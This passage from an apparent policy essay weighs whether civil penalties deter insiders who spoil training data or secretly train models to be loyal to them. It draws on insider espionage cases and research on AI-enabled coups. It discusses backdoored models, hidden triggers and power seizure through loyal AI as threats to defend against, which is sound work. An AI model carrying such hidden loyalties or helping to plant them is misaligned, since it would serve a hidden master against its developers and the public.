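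Known cases suggest that employees who betray their employers accept surprisingly little for it. The US Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* summarizes the charges that two Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, passed information about the Saudi government's critics to its officials. In 2022 a judge sentenced Abouammo to 42 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $242,000, about what he had received, though he was later resentenced. An engineer risking $7 million for that sum would have to believe that the chance of losing it was below about 3 percent. Keith O'Brien, the Rippling payroll manager, took $6,000 in one month. Either these people thought that nobody would catch them or they never compared the risk with the reward. If they thought that nobody would catch them, stories of colleagues who were caught would be more useful to an employer than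 larger penalties.

Alzabarah flew to Saudi Arabia in December 2015, the day after Twitter confronted him, and has not stood trial. An engineer who can leave the country loses only the assets they leave behind. If the hypothetical engineer had moved $3 million of the savings abroad and went home with the sponsor's bribe, a US judgment could take only the remaining $1 million. The engineer would also lose the unvested stock but keep the bribe, for a net loss of $1 million. A one-in-three chance of discovery is hardly a deterrent when that is all the engineer would lose.

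### The OpenAI recording case

A criminal case in San Francisco raises the same worry, although nobody has accused the defendant of altering a model. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), Abdulrahman Alfozan had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. On about September 30, 2026, staff found a recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI concluded that someone had installed it about two days earlier. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to attend meetings there. The FBI arrested him on October 9, and prosecutors charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, but he has not been convicted.

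*OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports that the engineer also allegedly uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones. Prosecutors also said that he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for October 12, and that his wife and son left without him. *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (CBS News, 2026) reports the allegation that a Saudi military official bought the family's tickets.

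Magistrate Judge Alex Tse first ordered the former OpenAI engineer held without bail as a flight risk. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to cover any bond. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*, the judge asked whether the consulate would cover even $10 million and compared the offer to a blank check.

On November 24 Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. Alfozan was to put up $500,000 himself, and three old friends were to guarantee the rest (Deccan Chronicle, *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case*, 2026). "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, because the government had not shown one. Alfozan's lawyer said prosecutors had conceded that they had found no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or acted for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors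 replied that the investigation was not over and that his computer held dozens of recordings of conversations at OpenAI in September, many of which might involve trade secrets (CNBC, quoted in Slashdot, *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released*, 2026).

Governments often help citizens in trouble abroad, so a consulate's offer of bail does not prove espionage. But it shows a weakness in any monetary penalty. A rich sponsor can pay an insider's bond, lawyers and even the judgment, and L may shrink to almost nothing. The final bond put Alfozan's own money and his friends' money at risk, which gives him a much better reason to stay.

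OpenAI's staff apparently found the recorder within about two days. A change to a model takes much longer to find, as the earlier examples show, but in one respect it is easier to trace than the theft of information. In another pending case, US Department of Justice prosecutors allege that an engineer's relative photographed his work screen about 24 times the night before a trip to Iran. File logs would not record photographs taken with a phone, but an engineer who alters a model has to use a system that the company could be monitoring.

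### The believer in a cause

An engineer might spoil training data because they think the model is too dangerous. If they would give $7 million to make the model fail, the fear of losing $7 million will not stop them. Ana Montes, an American defense analyst, made a similar choice when she passed secrets to Cuba for some 16 years and took no payment beyond her expenses.

In Becker's theory, people compare an offense with their best alternative, which suggests another way to influence such a person. A believer who thinks a regulator or the company's board will take a warning seriously has less to gain from sabotage. Good reporting channels might therefore deter these engineers better than any threat of damages, and a company that punishes people for raising concerns makes sabotage more attractive. Some believers also want to explain themselves and may confess after the damage is done, which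 makes the model easier to repair but doesn't prevent the harm.

### The person who expects lasting power

An engineer or executive might secretly train a model to serve them personally, in the hope that it will one day control a large part of the economy or a government. If success is worth $1 billion, a modest figure for such an ambition, and the engineer has $7 million to lose, the break-even chance of failure is 99.3 percent. For a chief executive worth $10 billion who hopes for $1 trillion, it is 99 percent. Whatever sum a court can take, the break-even chance approaches 100 percent as the prize grows. Success could also put the winner beyond the reach of any court, so only people who fail risk the penalty.

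This argument assumes the engineer is confident that the plan will work. An engineer who thinks an undetected loyalty has a one-in-a-thousand chance of earning $1 billion has an expected gain of $1 million, and the break-even chance is about 13 percent. Most engineers should be at least that doubtful, because a loyalty planted in today's model has to survive later training and pass into its successors, and the model must become powerful enough to matter before anyone notices. Civil penalties might therefore influence an ordinary engineer who fantasizes about power, but they would hardly affect a determined leader who controls the training process and expects to keep control of it.

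### Leaders, states and the case for suing anyway

Some researchers think this last group is the main danger. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that a small group, such as the leaders of an AI company or government, could use AI systems loyal to them to seize power. Leaders can waive security rules, and they will probably keep their jobs after AI has replaced most of the staff who might have noticed a secret change to a model. Banerjee and Aarne list nation-states first among threats to model integrity, ahead of insiders.

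If the main threat comes from senior executives and foreign states, civil law is aimed at the wrong people. A company sues through its managers and directors, so a chief executive who subverts a model helps decide whether the company sues over it. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf in some circumstances, but they are usually among the last to learn of a backdoor. Foreign states are immune from most suits and can cover their agents' losses.

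Ordinary engineers can also be dangerous, and the threat from them overlaps with the threat from leaders. A leader who wants a model to be secretly loyal to them will usually need someone to prepare the data and hide the training run. That person may be an engineer with a mortgage, who is much easier to deter than the leader. A written promise to record every change gives the engineer a reason to refuse, and something to point to if the leader fires them for refusing. This protection will weaken as AI agents take over more of the work, because leaders will be able to use software instead of an accomplice.

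Defenders of civil remedies can also argue that the law encourages companies to take precautions. A company must show that it took reasonable secrecy measures to win a trade-secret case, which gives it a reason to set access rules. An employer that wants to be able to prove a breach has to keep logs that identify individuals. If a contract treats engineers who confess more leniently, one may reveal a hidden trigger that no scanner would find.

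Antitrust law provides some evidence for the value of leniency. In 1993 the US Justice Department began promising automatic immunity to the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess before an investigation started. Miller, in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009), found that discoveries of cartels rose at first and then fell below their earlier level, as one would expect if more cartels were being exposed and fewer were forming. But cartel members confess partly because they fear that another member will do it first. An engineer who worked alone has no such fear, so leniency would probably work better on a group, or on an engineer who doesn't trust the sponsor.

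The prospect of a civil suit gives a company little extra reason to record who changes its model, because a company that might lose $60 million already has a strong reason to do so, and the hope of recovering $3 million net adds only about 5 percent to it. But the prospect of a suit can lead the company to keep more detailed records. An engineer debugging a training run needs to know what changed, while a lawyer needs to know who changed it, under which login and with what explanation, and needs the record to be intact 14 months later. Meeting these requirements costs little once the log exists. If doing so raises the chance of catching the hypothetical engineer from 20 to 40 percent, and the engineer stands to lose the savings and the stock, the expected result of taking the bribe goes from a gain of $1 million to a loss of $1 million. If the chance stayed at 20 percent, the company would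 have to take $20 million from the engineer to produce the same expected loss, but the engineer has only $10 million even after accepting the bribe.
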